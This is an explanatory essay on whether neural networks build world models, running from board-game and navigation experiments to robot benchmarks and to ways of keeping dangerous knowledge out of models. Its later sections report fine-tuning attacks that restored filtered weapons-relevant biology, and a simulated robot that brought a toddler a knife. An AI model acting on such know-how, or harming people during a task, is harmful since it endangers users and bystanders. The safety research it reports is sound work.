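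*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in a much smaller world, a four-by-four grid whose corners had new names in every example. A model trained on random walks combined the moves into a position by its eighth layer. When the researchers erased the activations for all past directions at that point, the model could still complete loops perfectly. Models trained to find shortest paths relied on the list of directions through all their layers. One of them found perfect routes on the kind of grid it was trained on, but only 3.6% of the routes straight across a five-by-five grid.

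The training objective matters too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained models on the Manhattan random walks for six passes instead of one. They trained one model to predict, as well as tokens, its own next activations from the current ones and the next move, which directly rewards learning a dynamics model. With random detours at 75% of turns, 95% of this model's routes were valid, against 85% for a model trained only to predict tokens. Its compression score was also higher (0.71 against 0.65).

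### Learning a new task from a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took a different approach, based on how a model learns from little data. Scientists use what they know about the world to draw conclusions from a few observations, and a model's knowledge may show in the same way. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to infer certain kinds of pattern from few examples.

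In the simplest case in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, a frog on a row of lily pads calls out "right", "left" or "stay" at each step. A network first learns to predict the calls. The researchers then randomly label each pad 0 or 1 and train the network a little further on 100 examples, each pairing a sequence of calls with the label of the pad where the frog ends up. If the network keeps track of the pads, it should give the same answer for any two new sequences that end on the same pad.

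Let $m_D(x)$ be the network's answer to input $x$ after further training on dataset $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the true state. Over 100 datasets with different random labels, the researchers measured

$$R = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad S = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

$R$ is high if inputs in the same state get the same answer, and $S$ is high if inputs in different states often get different answers. A network that always answers 0 gets a perfect $R$ but fails on $S$. The researchers rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

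With five pads, a transformer scored 0.48 on $R$ and 0.68 on $S$, although all its predicted calls were legal. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. For Othello, with boards as the states, a transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that had never seen it scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on Othello had not given the transformer any bias towards the board.

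But another experiment in the same paper suggests that much of what the transformer had learned from Othello did carry over. The researchers trained networks to answer simple questions about the board, such as whether there are more black discs than white. Earlier training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy on this question from 75% to 96%.

The random labels may be part of the problem, because two boards that differ in one square are no more likely to share a label than any other two. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to give such boards the same answer, which lowers its score on $S$ even if it represents both boards correctly.

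Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal. The transformer's score on $S$ was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. When the researchers trained a network to output the board itself, the network often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This fits what Rofin's team found about squares that don't affect the next move.

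### Good orbits and a false law of gravity

The best-known experiment in the paper is about planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also accounts for much else. Between a star and a planet with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$, it is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

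Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions, which it did almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then trained it further to output the force on a planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance.

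A very simple method served as a check. It received the true masses, positions and velocities and looked up the two most similar known cases. The formula search recovered Newton's law from this method's answers every time, so the search works when the answers are good.

A network that only predicts positions does not need to represent a planet's mass, because a light planet and a somewhat heavier one follow practically the same path around a star. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from every test orbit in the further training. The network then only had to work out how the force changes with distance, but it still failed to do so.

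This is good evidence that the network could not easily turn what it had learned into forces. It is weaker evidence that the network follows five absurd laws, since a formula search will produce something odd whenever the answers are inaccurate. *The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026) also raises a problem with the method, since further training may damage the knowledge it is supposed to reveal.

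A small test on three 2025 chatbots (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) shows how hard a failure can be to interpret. Each received the positions of 450 points along an orbit and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. Most answers were poor. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and all three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, even though they failed to apply it here.

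### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied that the network had failed because of how it received and used the data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more related than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens' representations with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. With positions represented this poorly, the network could hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

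Liu and colleagues first gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up from one prediction to the next, until the predicted planets crashed into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this by teaching the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. The network then predicted orbits better than the version with tokens, but it did so in Kepler's way, using the ellipse that the planet follows. Linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).

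The last change was to let the network see only the two most recent positions instead of 100. The results reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. A little mechanics shows why. If $\vec r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$, $\vec a_i$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} + \vec a_i\,\Delta t^2.$$

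The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the bend due to gravity. A network given a hundred past positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow it, but with only two positions, the natural way to predict the next is to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

The same equation makes the result a little less impressive. The acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of the two positions the network receives and the one it predicts, so a linear probe might find it in any network that predicts accurately and keeps its inputs. The experiment was also simpler than the original, with one planet and a star of fixed mass. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they did not show that the network could use the force for a new task, which Vafa and colleagues had tested.

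The network with the longer memory also predicted orbits more accurately. Training on prediction favours whichever method predicts best, which for undisturbed orbits was using an ellipse. The ellipse is also a model of the world, and it predicts well where a planet will be next year. But it can't predict what would happen if the star suddenly lost half its mass. When LeCun says that language models lack a world model, he means one that can predict the effects of changes like this.

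### Having a map and being able to rely on it

A taxi model can take a wrong turn because it has no proper map, because it has lost its place on a good one, or because it can't work out which way to go. The models trained on shortest paths mostly have the first problem. The random-walk model has the second on long rides, and removing its compass produced the third. It's hard to tell from the routes alone which problem a model has, so wrong routes don't show that it has no map. The orbit model raises another possibility, that a model represents the world in a way that suits its original task but not the new one.

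Why the model fails makes little difference to a passenger. The random-walk model drove off the map on 8.5% of rides between distant points and on about a quarter of rides with the hardest detours. A test on ordinary rides would not have revealed these failures, because the situations in which the model gets lost hardly ever occur on such rides. The repair doesn't help the passenger either, because it requires a program that already has a street map to supply the taxi's true position after every move.

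Knowing the reason for a failure does help developers improve the system. A model that loses its place may need more practice on long rides, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest, while a model without a map needs different training data. But their measurements of the map can't replace tests on difficult routes. A smaller model trained on the same random walks had a map no better than the large one's, yet lost its place only a third as often.

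## Do large language models keep track of the situations they write about?

Othello-GPT had to learn only one board, and the taxi models only one city. But stories can put any object in any place, so if a model trained on general text represents the situation in a story, it has to infer that situation from the story's words.

### Beakers of coloured liquid

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether BART and T5, two models trained on ordinary text, represent the situations a text describes. Some of their test texts listed the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions, such as draining one beaker or pouring it into another. After training the models a little further on these texts, the researchers used a linear probe to predict each beaker's final contents from the activations for the words that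 had introduced that beaker.

On T5, the probe was right about 75.5% of the beakers, compared with 62.7% for a rule that assumes nothing ever changes. The probe got every beaker in a text right only 14.3% of the time, but the no-change rule never did. Most of this ability came from training on general text. Without the further training, the probe still got 74.1% of beakers right on T5, while models trained only on the beaker texts reached at most 62.8%, no better than the no-change rule.

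An intervention showed that the models used this information. The researchers wrote two texts with the same starting contents, one of which ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. They ran the model on the first text, but replaced the activations for the words describing the second beaker with those from the second text. The edited activations implied that both beakers were empty, a state that neither text described. Of the instructions T5 then wrote, 75.4% made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited texts.

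BART and T5 had an advantage, however, because they process the whole input in both directions before they write anything. The activations for "the second beaker" can therefore reflect what happens to it later. Most of today's language models process text from left to right, so later words cannot change the activations for earlier ones. If these models keep an updated record of the beaker, they must keep it somewhere else.

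### Shuffling cups

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how left-to-right models keep track of a changing situation. The model reads a series of rearrangements, as if watching someone shuffle cups on a table, and has to give the resulting order after each one. David Barrington proved in 1986 that many other tracking problems can be translated into shuffling five objects, so the task is relevant beyond shuffling.

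The researchers trained small models, most of which had already learned from general text, on series of 100 rearrangements. They found no evidence that any model updated the order one rearrangement at a time, as a person would. Some models combined the rearrangements in pairs, then combined those pairs, and so on, a shortcut that Liu and colleagues had described in 2022.

After $\ell$ layers, the activations at each step contain the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ moves, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. Along the way, the network represents a change that would apply to any cups, such as "the first cup goes to third place", rather than an arrangement of particular cups.

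Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. Three cups can stand in six orders, three of which take an even number of swaps to reach and three an odd number, so this ruled out half the orders. The models then found the right one by combining moves. They generally did worse on long series of swaps than models that didn't use this shortcut. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which method a model learned. Li, Guo and Andreas left open whether models use either method when they read about situations in ordinary language.

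### Boxes and their contents

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied this question using the box test, which the small BabyLM models had mostly failed. A text describes the contents of seven boxes, such as an apple in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1, then gives instructions to put a watch into Box 1, take a jar out of Box 2, and move the apple to Box 1. The model must then complete "Box 1 contains the", and the right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. Training on program code makes models better at this, as Kim and colleagues reported in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), perhaps because programs constantly change the values of their variables.

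Tang and Zhao's team worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. If the model kept a running record of all the boxes, a probe at the end of the text should find every object. For objects that the text had mentioned, the probe identified the right location less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. A probe that tested only whether an object was in the box in question was right almost 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model didn't work through the changes to that box in successive layers either. It seems to collect everything relevant at once, when the last few words reveal which box the question is about.

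The model also has to leave removed objects out of its answer. In a sentence like "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model marks the word "jar", and the mark makes "jar" less likely to appear in the answer. When the researchers erased the mark from the activations for the object's name, the model listed the removed object again. Erasing it from the activations for the box number had no effect. The model therefore suppresses "jar" in answers about any box, not just Box 2. The original test couldn't reveal this because each object appeared in only one box. The researchers wrote new texts in which suppressing the object for every box would give a wrong answer, and also tried them on the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

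| Text | Correct answer | Object left out, 13B model | Object left out, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | The hat is still in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 still has a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | The peach is in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

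The hat example is slightly unfair, since a person might also assume that the writer had confused the boxes, but the pills example shows a clear mistake. Erasing the mark at a single layer corrected between 59% and 74% of the failures in these two cases.

The first probe's failure would be weak evidence by itself, as the early linear probes on Othello-GPT showed. But Tang and colleagues also used the mechanism they had found to predict specific mistakes, and the models made them. This is much better evidence that the models have no complete, up-to-date record of the boxes.

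Large language models still have a limited state model. When the model is asked a question, its activations represent the contents of one box, and its answer depends on the marks it has made along the way. This is close to Barenholtz's view that a system can work out what it needs when it needs it. The drawback is that the model loses track of the second pill, which it would not do if it had kept track of each pill separately.

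### Tracing answers through Claude

The models in these experiments are small or several years old. Anthropic has studied one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by breaking its activations down into features. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something recognizable, such as Texas. Researchers can trace which features activate which others as the model produces an answer.

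*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how a model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The question doesn't mention Texas, but features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore relied at least partly on the intermediate step of identifying the state, though the traces also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

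Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, also describes how the model writes rhymes. The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which it then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at this point, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

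In the Texas experiment, the model supplied a fact about the world because the answer depended on it. The rabbit experiment shows that a model trained to predict one token at a time can plan a piece of text by preparing for a token many steps away, but it doesn't show that the model can work out what would happen to a real rabbit.

Anthropic continued this research in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to the paper, Claude can report on, control and reason with a small set of its representations, while a much larger amount of processing happens automatically underneath. If so, a fact that a probe finds in the automatic processing might influence the next word without being available when the model reasons about the situation.

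### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz sort findings like these into three kinds of understanding. All three consist in seeing connections, but between different things.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to the bridge's name, to descriptions of it in several languages and to photographs of it. When Anthropic set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge.

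*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts to form facts. Some of these facts are fixed during training, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist. Others change as a text goes on, and for these Beckmann and Queloz rely on Othello-GPT.

*Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that produces them. The main example is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers "modulo 113", which means starting again from 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12, so 55 + 71 is 13. The network first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had also learned a method that worked on new sums.

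The method treats each number as an angle on a circle. To add $a$ and $b$, the network combines their sines and cosines using the formulas for adding angles, and then gives every possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

Each $k$ is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round one circle. A single circle doesn't clearly separate the correct answer from every wrong one. With $k = 1$, the correct answer 13 scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998. With $k = 40$, the score for 14 drops to −0.61, but 30 scores 0.99. The network added up the scores from five circles, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

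A commercial model's arithmetic is less tidy. To add 36 and 59, some parts of Claude 3.5's network compute that the result is about 92, while others separately compute that it ends in 5 or 95. Beckmann and Queloz find such parallel mechanisms throughout large models and call them a "motley mix". When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, and the name separately makes basketball more likely. A model has room for many mechanisms and there is little pressure to remove the worse ones, so memorized phrases, rough rules and sound methods all contribute to the same answer.

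Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the sentences are can outweigh it. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a good mechanism in a model isn't enough reason to trust its answers. The same caution applies to the box test. The activations for the box number also record which box an object has left, but the cruder mark on the object's name determines the answer.

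### From stories to rooms

The newest tests of whether models can handle spatial situations use robots. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid with a camera in its head. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and objects. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

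Results varied widely around the average, depending on the task. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without bumping into a package. GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

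These figures will soon be out of date. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best system's ability on precision tasks did not measurably improve in the year to August 2026, but its odds of success then rose 21-fold in three months. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of systems designed for robots.

RoboColiseum, another simulated test, measures spatial understanding separately from handling objects. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 came first among four general models with 76.28%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 75.99%. The general models beat specialized robot programs at understanding space and following instructions, but all four lost to a specialized program at tasks like opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognized a cooking pot but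 gripped it awkwardly until a prompt told it to use the handles. Even much weaker models can write that a pot has handles for lifting, but being able to state this fact did not ensure that the model applied it to the pot in front of the robot.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., December 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in writing and then simulated with the model controlling a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but as robots they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often such failures would happen in real homes. A written description already picks out the toddler and the knife and leaves out everything else in the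 room, which is much of what a state model has to do.

### What text prediction doesn't explain

None of these robots runs on text prediction alone. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* points out that "LLM" (large language model) now refers to agents that work with much more than text. Current models also learn from images and by reinforcement learning, write out their reasoning before they answer, and use tools. The clearest evidence about text prediction therefore comes from older models. The beaker tests on T5 show that text prediction can produce a rough model of a situation's state, which affects what the language model writes. The box tests on CodeLlama show how patchy such a state model can be.

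Written-out reasoning helps with this weakness by giving the model a running record that the network itself lacks. A model that writes "Box 1 now contains the peach and the watch" can reread that sentence and start from there, so it never has to combine more than one or two changes at a time. Tang and colleagues found another reason why this works. The activations for a box number record which box an object has left, but the signal fades as more operations follow. Writing out each step keeps the stretch of text short enough for the signal to last.

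A model trained to predict text is penalized only slightly for losing track of which box holds a pill, much as it is for missing the culprit in a mystery novel. If developers instead use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions about the pill, the reward depends entirely on naming the right box. This puts much more pressure on the model to track what matters, but the robot tests can't show how large the effect is because they don't compare the same model with and without this training.

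*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) allows a rough comparison between working from images and working from written descriptions. It tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. When the model used camera images to choose its movements, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two tests. When it used written descriptions to select ready-made movements, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at the easier one. Part of the difference may be because the ready-made movements left the model less room to adjust.

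Tools make at least as much difference. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of new models, found in 2026 that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that other developers have already trained. The supervising model has to represent where a cup is, for example, while the controller handles the arm's movement.

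A tool can also take over the tracking. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the "harness", an ordinary program around the model that calls its tools and can store the current state of a task. In RoboColiseum's block-placing task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all four arrangements when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without it. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempt to put it down. Four arrangements are very few, but this failure is what we would expect from a system that relies on an outside record of what it has already tried. Similarly, a chatbot that correctly answers a question about seven boxes may have written a short program to keep count, in which case the state model is in the program, not the network.

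## Language tools with little knowledge of the world

A general chatbot that can correct job applications has probably also learned a good deal of virology from the same huge collection of text, though the task does not require it. If developers could separate language skill from knowledge, they could offer tools that write, translate or summarise but lack the knowledge that makes a general model dangerous. Such a tool would be unable to help with a weapon, so it would not have to refuse. How much knowledge it could do without depends on the job.

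### What four jobs require

Correcting grammar requires the least knowledge of the world. Most corrections, such as changing "is" to "are" after "the dogs in my bedroom", depend only on the sentence. A few depend on more than that. For example, "The teacher was so bored that half the class fell asleep" is grammatical, but the writer almost certainly meant "boring", and a program can detect the mistake only if it has some knowledge of what makes a class fall asleep. A tool that missed such errors would still be useful.

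Translators need everyday knowledge, as Bar-Hillel argued with his example of the box in the pen. They also have to keep track of people. French has different words for male and female cousins, so someone translating an English novel into French has to remember whether a cousin is a man or a woman. But translators rarely have to supply facts that aren't in the text.

Suppose a patient's notes record that she started penicillin on Monday, had a rash on Tuesday and then switched to doxycycline. A tool that summarizes the notes has to give doxycycline as her current drug, which requires a state model of her treatment. It should also mention the rash, which may mean that she is allergic to penicillin, and leave out what she had for lunch. The notes don't explain why the rash matters and lunch doesn't, so the tool has to know some medicine.

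Of these tasks, advising a business requires the most knowledge of the world. A baker who asks whether to raise prices wants to know how customers and the bakery across the road would respond. A useful adviser needs a dynamics model of the market, along with current facts about rents, wages and the law. Almost any other subject could also matter to some business.

### Filtering the training text

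The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to remove the subject from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and a program flagged every document in the training data that contained at least two of the terms. The stronger of their two filters deleted every flagged document, 8.42% of those in the main training stage. The weaker filter differed in the final stage, where a small classifier reread the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of the remaining text.

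Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this subject, where guessing should give 25%, so a model can beat chance without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also had the models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no apparent loss in general knowledge outside biology, in common sense about physical objects, or in predicting the last word of a passage when doing so requires the whole passage.

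The researchers next tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose knowledge had only been suppressed after training. The attack was still small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble finding good text than computing power. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

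Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was far easier, and the filtered models did well when a question came with a scientific paper's summary containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful text, made models worse at using such a passage. But no defence worked against further training combined with a supplied passage.

Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a "medium"-sized model. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing.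 The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above that level, so there was little knowledge to remove.

They also found that a filter can do well in testing and still fail in use. A version of Claude sorted harmful from harmless documents better than any of their other classifiers. But when they used it to double-check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on everything. AI had written the test documents, and real web pages may differ enough to explain the failure.

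Companies already use filters of this kind. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially on biosecurity, out of the training data for a model whose parameters anyone can download, according to company documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents discards useful text and can still miss some of the unwanted material. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from short phrases quoted in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, so they could remove "insert the catheter" and keep the rest of the page. In the stricter version, they replaced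 each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict the original token.

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the method worked better on larger models. The largest model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, it did about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, but not in other subjects.

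The filtered models still produced medical words when asked medical questions, but almost always used them wrongly. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Another, in mostly coherent English, listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. A tool without medical knowledge is safe in one sense, but it is dangerous if it still writes about medicine. Rathi and Radford did not test summaries, but such a model should not be used to decide which parts of a patient's notes matter.

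After a little training in refusing medical questions, though, the model with blanked-out tokens refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that this is because it only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. With enough further training on medical text, the largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one, but this took 13 times as many tokens as it took to restore medical knowledge that had been suppressed in a model after training.

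Filtering also removes the knowledge for every user, including hospitals that need the medical part of it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative developed with the company AE Studio. The network has an extra group of neurons for each sensitive subject, and training on virology text changes only the virology group. The developer can later delete that group for most customers and keep it for a trusted laboratory. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deletion worked about as well as filtering, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore in tests of further training. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do with the knowledge. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

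### Keeping facts outside the network

A tool that needs facts may not need to memorise them. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that keeps common knowledge in its network and specific facts in a database. The paper's example is the sentence that Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769 in Ajaccio to Letizia Bonaparte. It is common knowledge that Napoleon had a mother who gave birth to him somewhere at some time. The date, the town and her name are specific facts that help with hardly any other sentence.

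To do this, they had GPT-4o mark the specific facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model learned to imitate these markings and went through about three billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million entries such as "Napoleon, birthplace: Ajaccio". In the training text, each marked fact now came with a query to the database and the reply. The usual penalty for poor predictions applied to everything except the replies:

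$$-\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $M$ is the set of positions that hold the database's replies. The model gains nothing by memorising a reply, but it does gain by asking for one at the right moment. When the finished model writes a query, a program looks up the answer and inserts it, and the model carries on from there.

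The largest model had 382 million parameters. A reference source supported 31.9% of the statements in the biographies it wrote, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same design and 34.0% for a version of Llama 2 about 18 times its size. It did as well as the ordinary model on five tests of language understanding. Deleting entries from the database immediately made those facts unavailable to the model without affecting the rest.

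Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised a similar goal in 2025 under the name "cognitive core". He meant a model with a few billion parameters that stores little encyclopaedic knowledge but can reason, use tools, and look up what it needs.

In *Co-LMLM*, published a year after the first paper, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the written queries with the model's own activations, which a search program matches against stored facts. This let them store any short piece of text, and one database, built from Wikipedia and other web pages, had 2.2 billion entries. They also tested what their models knew with the database switched off. The table compares the results for a 360-million-parameter model with the smaller Wikipedia database to those for an ordinary model trained on the same text.

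| Test | Ordinary model (%) | With the database (%) | Database off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Less well-known subjects (PopQA) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Deliberately hard questions (SimpleQA) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Supported statements in biographies (FactScore) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

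Without its database, the model did worse than the ordinary one on every test except the biographies, so much of the knowledge had stayed out of the network. It could still complete a third of the factual statements, but some of these can be guessed. For example, one has to be completed with the profession of Jaideep Sahni, an Indian born in 1968. The expected answer is "actor", which someone who had never heard of him might guess.

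A database protects against misuse only to the extent that the company controls it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can delete an entry or show it only to trusted customers. But someone who has a copy of the model can attach a different database, and the model has learned from the start to work with outside facts.

### Training on old text

A third way to limit a model's knowledge is to train it only on text from before a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court decisions. They first screened the text for anachronisms with a classifier. For comparison, they trained a model with the same design and amount of computing on modern web text. The two models performed similarly in basic language understanding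 and in handling numbers. Talkie scored lower on knowledge questions, but about half of that gap disappeared when the researchers dropped questions that nobody could have answered in 1930.

Scans of old text are full of misread letters, and a model trained on raw scans learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same texts typed out by people. Later facts are also hard to keep out of the training data. An earlier version of talkie could name some of Franklin Roosevelt's legislation from after 1932, and the 13-billion-parameter version has information about the division of Germany after the Second World War.

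Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced two such leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text that supposedly ended in 1913, but it had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The library catalogue had dated some journals by their first volume, so later volumes got into the training data. By the researchers' strict standard, at most 0.1% of the later events they tested had leaked. This low rate is less impressive because the model correctly recalled only 6.2% of the events from before 1914.

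TypewriterLM also did worse than GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, at choosing sensible endings for descriptions of everyday activities (36.2% against 48.2%, where guessing would score 25%). But the descriptions were in modern English. When Luo and colleagues had them rewritten in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM scored 40.0% and GPT-2 XL scored 41.2%. Much of TypewriterLM's apparent lack of common sense was therefore unfamiliarity with modern prose.

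Further training can easily expose a model to influences from after its cut-off date. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate talkie's answers while turning it into a chatbot, and one version began writing in lists like a modern assistant. To avoid such effects, Luo and colleagues took nearly every word of their model's practice answers from passages written before 1914. Modern knowledge can also enter through the prompt. Talkie was trained on no text about digital computers, but after being shown a few Python programs it could write some of its own. Given a function that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet, it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus. All its correct programs were this simple. PulseAugur's *Vintage AI trained on 1930s data learns to code* reports that after further training on 250 examples, talkie fixed a bug in a real software library,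 although one success is little evidence of how often it would fail.

Selecting training text by date is also a crude way to control what a model knows for safety. Books and journals printed before 1931 contain plenty about poison gas, because armies used it in the First World War, but nothing about most modern medicines.

### A missing subject and a missing ability

A model that has never read about viruses may still be able to follow a virology textbook in its prompt, but a model that could not represent situations at all would get nothing from it. The three methods produce models of the first kind. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could answer from a supplied passage, talkie could learn a little Python, and Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept general knowledge in the network. Karpathy's cognitive core would remove facts in order to preserve the ability to reason.

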